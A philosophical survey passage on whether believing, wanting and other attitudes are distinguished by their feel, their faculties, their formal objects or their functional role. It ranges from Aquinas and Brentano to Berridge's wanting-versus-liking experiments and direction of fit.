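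Premise (1) is also open to challenge, because the two states might differ in content after all. In *Another Look at Mode Intentionalism*, Mitchell (2020) argues that this is a serious possibility for perception, where the cases in the literature do not force us to say that people experience the type of state they are in. He sets aside the contrast between judging and wondering. In a 2023 thesis, Martinis argues instead that differences of content cannot account for how perceiving differs from thinking, and that the attitude must contribute something.

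Klausen (2008), in *The phenomenology of propositional attitudes*, accepts that attitudes have a feel but suggests that there may be no way to describe it except by describing what they represent. A farmer who tries to say what hoping for rain is like will soon talk about how welcome the rain would be. If hope feels different from belief because it presents the rain as welcome, the contrast argument supports those who distinguish mental states by their objects, and they can accept that believing and wanting feel different.

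### How people know which attitude they have

Pitt's main argument is that people can identify their conscious thoughts without inference, which they could not do unless each type of thought had its own feel. The same reasoning applies to attitudes. The farmer knows at once that this is hoping and not expecting, so hoping must have a recognisable feel. The argument fails if people could know their attitudes some other way, and philosophers have proposed several.

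One account of how people tell their own beliefs from their desires is inner detection. In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich picture beliefs and desires as representations in two boxes, where being in a box just means playing a certain role in the mind. A monitoring mechanism copies "it will rain tonight" from the belief box, adds "I believe that" to the front, and puts the result back in the belief box. A similar process reports desires. Neither process has to involve any feeling. In the 1990s, Alvin Goldman had doubted that people could detect a state's role directly, because a role depends largely on what the state would do in other circumstances. He first suggested that people detect felt qualities, but in *Simulating Minds* (2006) he proposed that they detect properties of the brain instead.

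Pitt considers a mechanism of this kind and objects that it would not let anyone identify a thought. If a nearby dog merely causes someone to think "this is a dog", that person has not seen that it is a dog. Similarly, he says, a thought that merely causes a true belief about itself does not let the thinker identify it. This may fairly describe what is special about seeing, but it doesn't show that the farmer would lack knowledge. Some people reliably wake a minute before the alarm without feeling an internal clock. If the farmer's reports of belief and desire were right as regularly as that, and for as good a reason, most people would say that the farmer knew.

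Dorsch raises another objection, that introspection never goes wrong in a healthy, rational person, whereas a causal process can, as eyesight does in an illusion. But Schwitzgebel seems to have been healthy and rational when he looked for his anger about the dishes and missed it. Dorsch also points out that a rational person who concludes that one of their judgements is unreasonable will give it up. Positing a detector explains how the judgement affects the person's opinion of it, but not why that opinion should then change the judgement. This is a gap, though it concerns what people do with self-knowledge more than how they get it.

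Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, using the same ability with which they read other people. They have more evidence in their own case, including images, inner speech and bodily feelings, but no direct access to their beliefs and decisions. If the farmer keeps glancing at the sky and hears an inner "come on", the farmer's mind concludes that this is wanting. On this account, feelings are evidence of an attitude, much as a friend's frown is evidence of worry. The account easily explains why people invent reasons for choices they never made.

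Carruthers's interpretive account explains less easily how someone lying still in the dark can tell at once that they want tomorrow's meeting to go well. Carruthers can say that the interpretation is fast and unconscious. Pitt argues that all inferential accounts lead to a regress, because to infer what I am thinking I would have to know other thoughts, and I would have to infer those from still others. This objection does not obviously apply to Carruthers's account, in which the inference starts from sensations and images and the person need not be aware of making it.

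The account that most favours objects is transparency, which comes from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If you ask people whether they believe there will be a third world war, they think about the state of the world, just as they would if you asked whether there will be one. They don't search their minds for a feeling of conviction. (Klausen's use of "transparent" is different, since he means that people can describe a feel only through what it represents.)

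In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Alex Byrne turned Evans's observation into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. You can follow this rule only by first taking *p* to be true, which is the same as believing it. The rule therefore gives you a true belief about what you believe, even though the truth of *p* is usually no evidence that you believe it. A farmer who looks at the clouds, concludes that it will rain, and adds "so I believe that it will rain" is right about the belief even if it doesn't rain.

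On this account, the farmer finds out about the belief by considering whether it is true that rain is coming. The farmer's desire is about the same rain, so only the formal object, truth, distinguishes the belief here. This gives limited support to sorting states by their objects, because the farmer began with the question "Do I believe it?" and so had already picked out a kind of state. One can use Evans's procedure to find out whether one has a certain belief, but not to find out whether a state one has already noticed is a belief or a wish.

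Transparency fits desire less easily than belief. A farmer cannot find out whether she wants it to rain tonight by considering whether it will. Byrne proposes that people ask instead whether the thing is desirable. This often works, but a smoker can want a cigarette while thinking it undesirable, and someone who is deeply gloomy can agree that a walk would be lovely without wanting to go. The rule for belief is attractive because anyone who concludes that it will rain thereby believes it. The rule for desire lacks this guarantee, since a person can conclude that rain would be desirable without wanting it.

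It is also unclear whether people discover what is desirable just by looking at the world. When Katja Grace tried out the idea of drinking some water, she thought about water but waited for her own reaction. A defender of feelings can fairly argue that, at least in this case, feeling plays a part in knowing what we want that it doesn't need to play in knowing what we believe.

### Belief in dreamless sleep

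A farmer in dreamless sleep feels nothing, but still believes that wheat needs water and still wants a good harvest. Most of a person's beliefs and desires are standing states like these. Horgan and Tienson restrict their claim that beliefs and desires have a feel to those states "when conscious", so it doesn't cover the sleeper's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* treats standing beliefs as a difficulty for the view that all aboutness depends on felt experience, since there may be too few felt states to account for them. Klausen (2013), in *Losing belief, while keeping up the attitudes*, notes that belief is the standard example of a cognitive state yet seems a poor fit for cognitive phenomenology. Tim Crane and David Chalmers both take experience seriously, but have denied that belief is a conscious or felt state.

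Even if the sleeper's belief has a feel that the sleeper isn't feeling, nobody could use that feel to sort states by introspection. Pitt thinks it at least conceivable that a state could have such qualities without being like anything for the person who has it.

A more promising view is that a standing desire is a disposition to have felt episodes of wanting. Sugar in a cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. Similarly, the sleeping farmer's state might count as a desire because the farmer would feel a longing on waking and thinking about the harvest. Mendelovici, in *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, mentions a view like this but describes a case that doesn't fit it. A driver may be prone to sudden urges to steer off the road without having any lasting desire to do so. Mendelovici proposes instead that people's standing desires are the ones they are disposed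 to accept as their own, and the driver is not disposed to accept these urges.

The disposition also produces much more than feelings. Because the farmer wants a good harvest, he gets up early, repairs the gutters and turns down a job in town, mostly without any pang of longing. If the desire is a disposition, anyone who defines it by feelings has to explain why the occasional pang should define it rather than all that conduct.

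Mendelovici raises a further problem for anyone who says that attitudes differ only by a raw feel, which represents nothing. Someone who wants a full water tank and believes that opening the lid will fill it has a reason to open the lid, but someone who merely believes that the tank will be full does not. It is hard to see how adding a raw feel to that belief would supply a reason. A feel that presented a full tank as good might supply one, but then the reason would come from what the state represents.

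Some kinds of conscious episode, such as judging, wishing and wondering, might still be defined by how they feel, if the contrast argument holds up against sceptics' objections. These kinds could be rough, since Mendelovici thinks that people can tell belief-like, desire-like and intention-like states apart by introspection but need something more to distinguish hoping from wishing. Belief and desire in general cannot be defined this way, because people have most of their beliefs and desires without any such feeling.

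## Mental faculties and the objects that define them

Premise (3) of the argument for objects is that faculties such as the intellect and the will are no better than feelings at distinguishing standing beliefs from standing desires, because people identify a faculty only through the acts they use it to explain. Faculties might seem better suited to the task because, unlike feelings, they last through dreamless sleep.

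Aristotle supplied part of this premise but still believed in mental powers, as did Thomas Aquinas. Locke and Spinoza attacked the usual talk about faculties, but they were not trying to replace faculties with objects.

### Aristotle's two tests

In *De Anima*, Aristotle explains powers by their acts and acts by their objects. It is easy to accept that powers are explained by acts, because nobody could understand what it is to be able to swim without knowing what swimming is. This order of explanation differs from the order in time, since a child has to be able to see before it sees anything.

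The step from acts to objects is natural for eating, which always involves food. Aristotle also sorts desires by their objects. For him, desire in general is appetite for what is pleasant, hunger is desire for the dry and hot, and thirst is desire for the cold and moist.

He also tells powers apart by checking whether one can exist without the other. Plants feed and grow but do not perceive, so feeding and perceiving must be different powers. Some animals have touch and no other sense. These observations do not require a theory of objects.

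This test cannot distinguish perception from appetite. Aristotle thought that any animal able to perceive can feel pleasure and pain, and therefore has desires. He had noticed that when certain insects are cut in two, each half keeps sensing and moving, and he inferred that each half has appetite too. Since he never found one power without the other, he could distinguish them only by definition.

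### Aquinas's rule

Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, turned Aristotle's advice into a general rule in *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He begins by arguing that a power is always a power to do something, so powers differ in kind when their acts do. He then has to show that acts differ in kind when their objects do.

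For this he divides powers into passive and active. A passive power needs something to act on it, and that thing is its object. Colour, for instance, is an object of sight because it starts an act of seeing by affecting the eye. The object of an active power is its goal, as full size is the goal of growth. An act's kind depends on where it starts or ends. Heating differs from cooling because it starts from something hot and ends in heat. Since objects are these starting points and ends, they determine the kinds of act, and thereby the kinds of power.

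Aquinas distinguishes powers only by differences in what they concern by their very nature. Otherwise, the farmer would absurdly need one power for wanting rain and another for wanting sunshine. Sight by nature concerns colour, so it doesn't matter whether the coloured thing is a musician, a grammarian or a stone. White and black are opposites, but both belong to sight because both are colours.

This limit seems to make the rule circular. To know which differences between objects matter, we have to know what the power concerns by nature, and we were supposed to learn that from the objects. For the senses, we can avoid the circularity because the object of a passive power is what activates it. If someone paints a stone, it looks different, but if a musician forgets how to play, he looks the same as before. We can discover the object of sight by finding out what affects sight. But then the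 rule depends on causes and starts to resemble sorting by functional role.

Appetite is harder to define by its object. A thing may attract someone because it is wet, cheap, new or a neighbour's property. Anyone who says that all these features attract people by making the thing seem good has to defend that claim, because goodness is harder to identify from the causes of appetite than colour is from the causes of sight.

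Aquinas also considers the objection that if different objects made different powers, one thing could not come under two powers, yet people both know and desire the same thing. He replies that the same thing can fall under different aspects. A few questions later in the *Summa*, he explains that we apprehend a thing as something we can perceive or understand, and desire it as suitable or good. So the farmer's belief and desire can concern the same rain and still have different objects in the sense that distinguishes powers.

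The reply shows that a difference of aspect is possible, but not that it is enough to separate the two powers. The intellect can consider goodness too. A former farmer may judge that rain would be good for the wheat without caring whether it falls. *The Specific Powers of the Soul*, another part of the *Summa*, makes the difficulty worse by giving the intellect an object that includes everything, being in general.

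In the same place, Aquinas gives a different and more convincing reason for separating appetite from knowledge. An objector points out that every power already seeks its own object, as the eye seeks something to look at, so a separate power of appetite seems unnecessary. Aquinas answers that an animal wants what it sees for uses besides seeing it. He adds that in perception and understanding, a likeness of the thing comes to be in the soul, while in desire the soul is drawn towards the thing itself. This separates knowing from wanting by how the soul relates to the thing rather than by a difference between two objects, and it may well be the right way to tell them apart.

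Aquinas's view also shows that premise (3) does not force a choice between objects and faculties. In his system, the object determines what kind of power someone has, and having the power explains how that person can perform the act. He could agree that we identify faculties through their acts and still consider faculties useful.

### Locke and Spinoza against faculties

Locke's joke about the digestive faculty is part of a longer attack on treating the will and the understanding as agents. In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay*, he writes that "powers are relations, not agents". If we count the will and the understanding as things that act, he argues, we should also recognise faculties of speaking, walking and dancing. Philosophers had said that the will obeys the understanding, or fails to, but nobody thinks that the power of singing obeys the power of speaking. One act can lead to another,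 as singing a tune may lead someone to dance, but the person does both.

He defines the will as the power to choose or prefer an action. So he agrees with Aristotle that acts come before powers, but he identifies the acts by introspection, which is unreliable according to premise (2).

Saying that a power produced something can be informative. In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Molière is right to mock this answer, since it doesn't explain how opium works. But we do learn from it that something in the opium, rather than the circumstances in which it is taken, puts people to sleep.

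The more serious problem with using faculties to classify mental states is circularity. Suppose someone classifies the farmer's state as a decision because the will produced it. If asked how they know the will produced it, they can only answer that it is a decision. Unless there is another way to tell which faculty produced the state, mentioning the will doesn't help classify it. This is the best argument for premise (3), and it doesn't depend on Locke's complaint about little agents.

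Spinoza went further in the second part of his *Ethics* (1677). In a note to proposition 48, he says that faculties of understanding, desiring and loving are either fictions or general terms that people have formed from particular cases. The will is related to particular volitions as stoniness is to particular stones, in that stoniness is something stones have in common and does not produce them.

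Spinoza uses "will" to mean affirming and denying, not desire. In Proposition 49 he argues that even an individual act of affirming is not separate from the idea affirmed. His example is the affirmation that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. This affirmation requires the idea of a triangle, and he holds that the idea of a triangle already includes the affirmation. He concludes that will and understanding are the same. On his view, a mind that perceived a winged horse and nothing else would take the horse to be there. Most of us don't believe in winged horses only because we have other ideas that rule them out.

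If this is right, the farmer's belief is the idea of rain tonight, unopposed by any other idea. Its content and its relations to other contents would make it a belief, without any further act of judging. But the triangle is a favourable example, because the idea of a triangle may include facts about its angles. The idea of tonight does not include rain, and the farmer can easily think about rain without expecting it. Spinoza can reply that the farmer is then also thinking of dry nights. In that case, believing differs from merely thinking in how the ideas affect one another, which is closer to a difference in functional role than in object. And since Spinoza has set desire aside, his argument does not explain how believing differs from wanting.

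Later philosophers continued to name faculties. Immanuel Kant treated desire as a separate faculty, a view Brentano later criticised. In the twentieth century, the concept of a formal object was more successful than the concept of a faculty, which it had once helped to define.

### Formal objects in the study of emotion

Kenny brought formal objects back in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), which one reviewer treated as a combination of Aquinas and Wittgenstein. He was arguing against the view that emotions are just feelings. The best-known version of that view came from William James, who held in 1884 that fear is the awareness of one's own bodily reactions to danger, such as trembling.

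One objection to James is that different emotions may involve much the same bodily changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* describes the experiment philosophers usually cite. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with epinephrine, a stimulant, and put them in a room with an actor who acted either angry or giddy. The subjects' mood tended to follow the actor's. Many readers concluded that a person's understanding of the situation, rather than arousal, determines which emotion they have. This was too sweeping, since later research found distinct bodily profiles for a few emotions, but bodily feelings still do little to distinguish guilt from shame or embarrassment.

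Formal objects seem to offer a better way to distinguish mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kenny's definition, on which the formal object of a state is the characteristic that something must have if the state is to relate to it at all. The encyclopedia calls this too strict, but Kenny had allowed for merely apparent values. Mulligan quotes him as saying that the formal object of envy must be "something believed to be good". In one of Kenny's examples, a man can envy his neighbour for fruit trees that are in fact his own, provided he thinks they stand on the neighbour's land.

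Adding belief creates a new difficulty because, as Mulligan points out, someone can admire a gesture without believing that it is graceful, and a creature with no concept of value might still have emotions. A baby can be frightened by a loud noise without judging it to be dangerous. If so, fear does not require a belief about its formal object.

Philosophers have since disagreed about where the formal object belongs. Mueller (2021) discusses the view that fear is directed at its object as a danger. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni deny that danger is part of the content of fear. They hold that fear is an attitude that is correct when its object is dangerous, much as belief is correct when its content is true. Rossi and Tappolet reply, in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions*, that Deonna and Teroni's main argument for this view fails. Milona (2021) suggests that those who think of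 emotions as perceptions of value should distinguish one emotion from another by content, as we might distinguish seeing from hearing.

This disagreement matters for the strong thesis about objects because, if Deonna and Teroni are right, two people can represent a dog in exactly the same way while one fears it and the other is interested in it. The formal object would then be a standard for fear, but not something the frightened person represents.

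Teroni (2007), in *Emotions and Formal Objects*, also questions whether formal objects are what make emotions differ in kind. He argues that people's emotions respond to ordinary facts and not to information about value. A walker who meets a growling dog responds to its teeth and growl, and does not need to detect its dangerousness as well. Formal objects still have an important role in Teroni's theory, but they do not sort emotions into kinds. This seems sensible, because knowing that fear is correct only in the face of danger helps us criticise fears, even if we recognise fear in some other way.

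### Is the good anything more than what people desire?

Explanations that mention a formal object can sound empty, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "I am disgusted because it is disgusting." The suspicion is that people identify the disgusting only as whatever disgusts them. If so, the disgusting cannot help define disgust.

We can answer this charge in the case of fear. A bridge is dangerous if it is likely to collapse under people, whether or not anybody is afraid of it. That is also why a fear can be mistaken, as when someone is terrified of a shih-tzu. If "dangerous" meant only "feared", the shih-tzu would be dangerous to anyone who feared it, and no fear could be mistaken.

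The charge does not apply to belief either, because we can explain truth without mentioning belief. It is true that it will rain tonight if it will rain tonight. But this makes truth look superfluous. Mulligan considers the objection that a judgement that it will rain is correct just when it will rain, so truth is not needed as a further object. He also argues that judging that it is raining cannot be the same as judging that it is true that it is raining, since that would start a regress. Truth may be the right standard for belief, but the farmer seems to have only the rain in mind.

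Desire is the hard case for defining mental faculties by their objects. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that whatever a man desires is what he, for his part, calls good. Spinoza says in the third part of the *Ethics* that we judge things good because we want them, rather than the other way around. If "good" means only "desired", then saying that desire is directed at the good just means that it is directed at what is desired. The same could be said of any attitude, since belief is directed at what is believed, so this would not help distinguish a desire from a belief.

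Aquinas comes close to this circle. Near the beginning of the *Summa* he explains goodness by desirability and quotes Aristotle's remark that the good is what all things desire. He avoids the circle by adding that everything desires its own perfection. The good for wheat, for example, is whatever helps it become a full-grown plant of its kind. This defines "good" independently of desire, but people plainly want many things that do not perfect them. A defender has to make the weaker claim that whatever people want *seems* good to them.

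In *Desires, Values and Norms*, Massin discusses Gary Watson's case of a squash player who wants to hit an opponent with the racket. The player may well believe, on reflection, that doing so would be bad. Someone who defines desire by the good can reply that hitting the opponent seemed good at that moment. But the definition is circular again unless this seeming is something other than wanting to hit the opponent. It might be a perception or feeling of value, but then the defender has to describe it without relying on the desire.

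One could instead define the good as what is *worth* desiring. This allows for mistaken desires, since people can want what is not worth wanting, so the claim that desire concerns the good is no longer empty. But this definition still mentions desire, so it would not help someone work out what a desire is. It is best used to say when a desire is correct.

Treating the good as the formal object of desire raises another problem, because many philosophers also treat it as the formal object of emotions. A farmer who is glad about the rain and a farmer who wants it would both be responding to the rain as good, so formal objects could not distinguish gladness from desire. Massin adopts a solution from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, on which emotions present things as good or bad, but desires present them as things that ought to be. This "ought" is not specifically moral, since people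 can want a glass of Burgundy without thinking that they have a duty to drink it.

Massin argues that desire matches what ought to be and emotion matches the good, because each pair behaves the same way when its content is negated. If it ought to rain, then it ought not to stay dry, and vice versa. Similarly, wanting it to rain is equivalent to being averse to its not raining. By contrast, it may be good that a neighbour brings round a cake without being bad if the neighbour does not, and someone who would be delighted by a cake need not be upset at getting none.

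Arguing from the pattern of negation is better than simply announcing a formal object, because anyone can check the pattern without first agreeing on a definition of desire. But the argument does not give a complete definition. As Massin says, people can think that things are already as they ought to be, but they cannot desire what they think is already the case. A farmer standing in the rain may feel that it ought to be raining without desiring that it rain. A state therefore needs something besides the formal object to be a desire.

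### Finding the mechanism

The circle behind premise (3) depends on having no other way to identify a faculty, but scientists found another way for digestion long ago. In the 1820s the American army surgeon William Beaumont treated Alexis St Martin, whose gunshot wound had healed with an opening into his stomach. Beaumont drew off some of the gastric juice, put meat in it, kept it warm and watched the meat dissolve. In 1836 Theodor Schwann identified pepsin, one of the substances responsible. "The digestive faculty" explained nothing in Locke's day, but it had something to refer to, and chemists can now identify pepsin without observing a person digest food.

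A modern defender of faculties can hope for the same with the mind. On this view, a faculty is a mechanism in the brain. People may first suspect that it exists because of what it does, but they can later identify it by its location, its chemistry or the effects of damage to it. Premise (3) would then hold only at the start of an inquiry into faculties.

When Aquinas counts the senses, he rejects the proposal to sort them by their organs. In *The Specific Powers of the Soul* he says that organs exist for the sake of powers, so nature made different organs to serve different powers. Even if he was right about their purpose, differences between organs could be excellent evidence of differences between powers.

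Neuroscientists also still use Aristotle's test of whether one power can exist without another. They look for damage or drugs that change one ability and leave another alone, and are more confident that two mechanisms are involved if they can change either ability without the other. Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan used this approach to separate wanting something sweet from liking its taste, which usually go together.

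The experimenters measured liking by facial reactions. Rats given sugar lick their lips and stick out their tongues, as human babies do, while a bitter taste makes them gape. The experimenters put the solution into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, so that the animal did not have to seek it out, and counted the reactions on slow-motion video. They measured wanting separately, by how much an animal ate or how readily it went to get a reward.

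Many scientists at the time thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson tested this with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. The treated rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when sugar reached their tongues, they showed as many signs of liking as normal rats. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson reported the same result in rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions.

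Increasing wanting did not increase liking either. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) made rats eat eagerly by stimulating a part of the hypothalamus. During stimulation, the rats showed no more signs of liking sugar and, if anything, more signs of disliking it. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual outside their brain cells. These mice set off faster down a runway towards a sweet reward and stopped less often on the way, but they showed no more liking for the taste of sugar than ordinary mice did.

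Liking has its own mechanisms. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into rats at various points in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. In a spot of about one cubic millimetre, the drug greatly increased signs that the rats liked sugar. At many points nearby, it made them eat more without making them like the taste more.

These results count against sorting mental states by material object, because wanting and liking concern the same sugar and the experimenters changed one without the other. A supporter of formal objects can answer that wanting concerns the sugar as something to get, while liking concerns it as pleasant on the tongue. That may be true, but nobody used this difference to separate the two states. The experimenters relied on what the animals did and which intervention changed it, and anyone who now describes the two formal objects is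 drawing on their results.

The experiments are less relevant to the farmer's belief and desire, because they separate wanting from enjoyment and did not test belief. Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards rewards and their cues, which may occur without any thought of a goal. His measure of liking, the rats' facial reactions, is also open to question. In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats make much the same faces after surgery that disconnects the upper part of the brain, so the reactions alone do not prove that the animal feels pleasure.

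Mechanisms may not match the kinds of mental state that people ordinarily recognise, either. In 2008 Alexis Faure and colleagues, including Berridge, injected a drug into the nucleus accumbens of rats. Injections near the front made the rats eat more, while injections further back made them behave as if frightened. Blocking dopamine in the same place prevented both effects, so someone who sorted mental states by dopamine alone would group desire with fear. To tell which state an injection has produced, an experimenter still has to see whether the rat goes for the food or kicks bedding at a threat.

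## Believing and wanting the same thing

Premise (4) of the argument for objects is that believing, wanting and deciding differ in their objects. But a farmer can believe that it will rain tonight and also want it to, which looks like a counterexample. Both states are about the same rain, and both represent it as falling tonight. If two states of different kinds can share an object and a content, neither the object nor the content makes them different.

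The objection doesn't need one person to believe and want the same thing at the same time. The farmer can want rain in the morning and come to expect it by the evening, or can expect it while a neighbour who has heard no forecast wants it. This matters because one might doubt that anybody is ever in both states at once. Massin remarks that people cannot desire what they think is already the case, and the same may be true of rain that the farmer regards as certain.

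A defender of premise (4) can follow Aquinas and say that the two states concern the rain under different aspects, or deny that their contents are the same. Most philosophers have instead accepted the objection and looked for the difference outside the object. Brentano found it in the way a state presents its object, and functionalists find it in what the state does.

### Brentano's three classes

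Brentano, who published *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* in 1874, wanted psychology to become a science. He thought it first needed a classification of mental states, because he expected most psychological laws to hold for only one class. Similarly, a physicist who had not yet separated heat, light and sound would not get far with the laws of any of them.

Brentano began by separating the mental from the physical. By a physical phenomenon he meant something that appears to the senses, such as a colour, a chord or warmth. Seeing the colour and hearing the chord are mental, and unlike the colour and the chord, they have an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we feel love or desire, we love or desire something. Brentano concluded that having an object in this way, which is called intentionality, is the mark of the mental.

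He reasoned that since having an object is what makes a state mental, the main kinds of mental state should be the main ways of having an object. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Classification of Mental Phenomena*, compares this to sorting vehicles. A vehicle is a machine that gets people from one place to another, so it is natural to sort vehicles by whether they fly, float or roll.

Brentano distinguished three ways a mental state can have an object. In presentation, something simply appears to a person, as when somebody hears a word and understands it. In judgement, the person accepts the thing as true or rejects it as false. This class includes perception and memory as well as belief. In the third class, the person takes the thing to be good or bad. Brentano had trouble naming this class and called it "interest", "emotion" or "love and hate". It covers grief, hope, wishes, decisions and a liking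 for wine. Judgement and interest both depend on presentation, since nobody can believe in or want something that hasn't come to mind.

A farmer who understands the question "Will it rain tonight?" has a presentation of the rain. Answering yes adds a judgement, and wanting the rain adds an interest. All three states have the same object, which is why Brentano divided mental states by mode, the way they are directed at an object, and not by the object itself. People can believe in, want or dislike anything they can think of, so the same object can occur in every class. Sorting by object would put the farmer's belief and desire together, as thoughts of rain, and would separate wanting rain from wanting sunshine.

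Brentano also argued that believing a thing adds nothing to its content. Someone who is asked whether there are red trees can join the idea of a tree with the idea of red and still have no opinion, so judging cannot consist in joining ideas, as many philosophers had held. Nor does the believer join the thing to the idea of existence. Denying a combination does not deny its parts, so a person who denies that there are learned birds does not deny that there are birds. If a person who says "There is no rain" denied only a combination of rain and existence, they would not be denying the rain itself, but they are. Brentano concluded that a judgement accepts or rejects the thing itself. If he was right, a belief cannot differ from a desire by having existence in its content.

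Most psychologists since Kant had put feeling and will in separate classes, but Brentano thought there was no natural place to divide them. Someone may be sad at lacking a thing, long for it, hope that it will come, want to get it, find the courage to try, and decide to act. Each step is very like the next, even though sadness and decision seem very different, and at every step the person is for or against something.

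Brentano also pointed out that people can compare the strength of feelings and desires with one another, but not with the strength of a belief. Someone can say that their joy at having a thing is greater than their desire for it was, but it would be absurd to say that rain is twice as likely as it is pleasant. Ordinary language groups feeling with will too. The German word *Lust* means pleasure, but *Hast du Lust?* means "Do you want to?"

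### Testing the inference

Defining mental states by their directedness doesn't settle how to divide them into kinds. A definition of vehicles doesn't settle how to sort them either, and a shipping company may reasonably sort them by what they carry. More seriously, directedness involves both a mode, or way of being directed, and an object. Someone who agrees that kinds of mental state are kinds of directedness could therefore still sort them by object, so Brentano needs a separate reason for preferring modes.

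Dewalque (2018), in *Natural Classes in Brentano's Psychology*, finds such a reason in the theory of classification that Brentano took from Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill. Mill observed that white things have almost nothing in common except being white, whereas the members of a natural class share many features beyond those used to pick them out. Brentano believed his modes mark off natural classes. Judgements come in opposed pairs, affirming and denying. They vary in conviction, they can be correct or mistaken, and one can lead to another by inference. Bare presentations have none of these features. Love and hate are also opposed, and they vary in their own kind of strength. They can be morally right or wrong, and people often come to love one thing because they already love another.

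This is a better argument than the one from the mark of the mental. It counts heavily against sorting by material objects, since picturing rain, dreading it and expecting it have little in common besides the rain. It also doesn't depend on the claim that every mental state has an object, which philosophers still dispute. Tănăsescu (2017) argues in *The Intentionality of Sensation and the Problem of Classification of Philosophical Sciences* that, on Brentano's own description, a sensation contains a colour without being directed at it. Sad moods also often seem to be about nothing in particular.

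However, a functionalist could use the same list. Leading to other judgements by inference is something judgements do, and conviction shows largely in what people are willing to rely on. The list is good evidence that belief and desire are different natural classes, but it does not show that the mode makes them different.

It is also hard to say when two modes differ enough to make separate classes. Dewalque considers three tests that Brentano mentions and thinks none of them is conclusive. William Hamilton's test was whether one mental capacity could be derived from another. Brentano rejected it because nobody could derive seeing blue from seeing red, so the test would require a separate class for each colour. He argued that feeling and will belong in one class because a gradual series runs from sadness to decision. G. F. Stout answered that two distinct attitudes mixed in varying proportions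 would also produce a gradual series, just as black and white paint produce a range of greys.

The remaining test is whether a person can have both attitudes to the same thing at once. Brentano remarked that believing a thing must be quite different from loving it, because otherwise there could be no sad news. A farmer with hay lying in the field can believe that it will rain and hate the fact. But people can also love and hate a single event, and by this test their love and hate would belong to different fundamental classes. Sad news shows that a person can believe something without liking that same thing, but it doesn't settle how fundamental the difference between the two attitudes is.

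Brentano ultimately appealed to inner perception, which he called the arbiter of such disputes, though he knew that his opponents appealed to theirs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)* explains how he distinguished it from inner observation. Inner perception is the awareness of a mental state that comes with simply having it, without any act of attention. Inner observation means attending to a state, which Brentano thought people could do only afterwards, in memory. A sailor who mistakes a cloud for land is right about having a visual experience but misinterprets it.

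This distinction protects much less from error than Brentano needed. Even if the farmer's awareness of wanting rain can't be mistaken, classifying that state requires comparing it with others, which takes memory and interpretation. Brentano himself wrote that every description involves comparison as well as perception. His claim that wanting and grieving belong to one class is therefore as fallible as any other claim of introspective psychology.

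His students' disagreements support this. Most accepted modes as the right basis for a classification, but nearly all revised his list. Meinong recognised two main classes, cognitive and emotional. Edmund Husserl grouped presentation with judgement, which Brentano sometimes considered doing too. Titchener, the critic of the Würzburg reports, concluded in *Systematic Psychology*, published posthumously in 1929, that this approach would lead to "only psychologies". Still, none of these revisions merged believing with wanting.

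It is also unclear what it means to present rain as good. Brentano insisted that wanting something is different from judging it good. Kriegel agrees in *Brentano's Evaluative-Attitudinal Account of Will and Emotion*, since a person can think an ice cream is good without feeling like having one. This distinction gives Brentano an answer to Watson's example of a squash player who wants to hit an opponent while believing it would be bad. The desire presents the blow as good although the player believes otherwise, just as a spoon in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight.

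But Brentano also held that people get their idea of goodness from their own experience of loving and hating. To learn what it means to present rain as good, a person would therefore have to want something and notice what wanting is like. So "presents as good" labels the difference between wanting and believing more than it explains it. The account also leaves out the farmer in dreamless sleep, who still has a lasting desire for a good harvest. Brentano denied that there is any unconscious mental activity, so he could not say that this desire presents the harvest in any way while the farmer sleeps.

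### The shopping list

Functionalists can account for the sleeping farmer, because a state can have a role while nobody is attending to it. Many of them start from an example that Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both pieces of paper say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his record by crossing out a word. The shopper's mistake was in what he did, not in his list, so altering the list would not correct it.

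The example helps because the two pieces of paper can have exactly the same words on them. Philosophers came to compare belief to the detective's record and desire to the shopping list. They say that belief and desire have opposite directions of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match a desire. If tonight stays dry, the farmer who expected rain was mistaken, while the farmer who wanted rain was just unlucky.

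The comparison fits desire less well than it fits belief, though. The shopper who comes home with margarine has made a mistake, but when the farmer wants rain and none falls, no one has made a mistake. Anscombe was contrasting mistakes in judgement with mistakes in performance, and wanting rain is not a performance, so the shopping list seems a better model of an intention than of a wish. In a doctoral dissertation, Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually understand her contrast in terms of direction of fit, and instead develops it into an account of intentional action.

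"Supposed to" also needs explaining. In 1994 Michael Smith replaced it with a claim about what states tend to do. Letting *p* stand for any content, his proposal was roughly this:

- A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*.
- A desire that *p* tends to survive such a perception, and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*.

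Two farmers are in a barn without windows. One believes that it is raining, and the other has no idea but wants it to be. They open the door and see a dry yard and a clear sky. The first farmer immediately stops believing that it is raining, while the second still wants it to be, perhaps more than before. The belief and the wish have the same content, that it is raining, but the same sight affects them in opposite ways.

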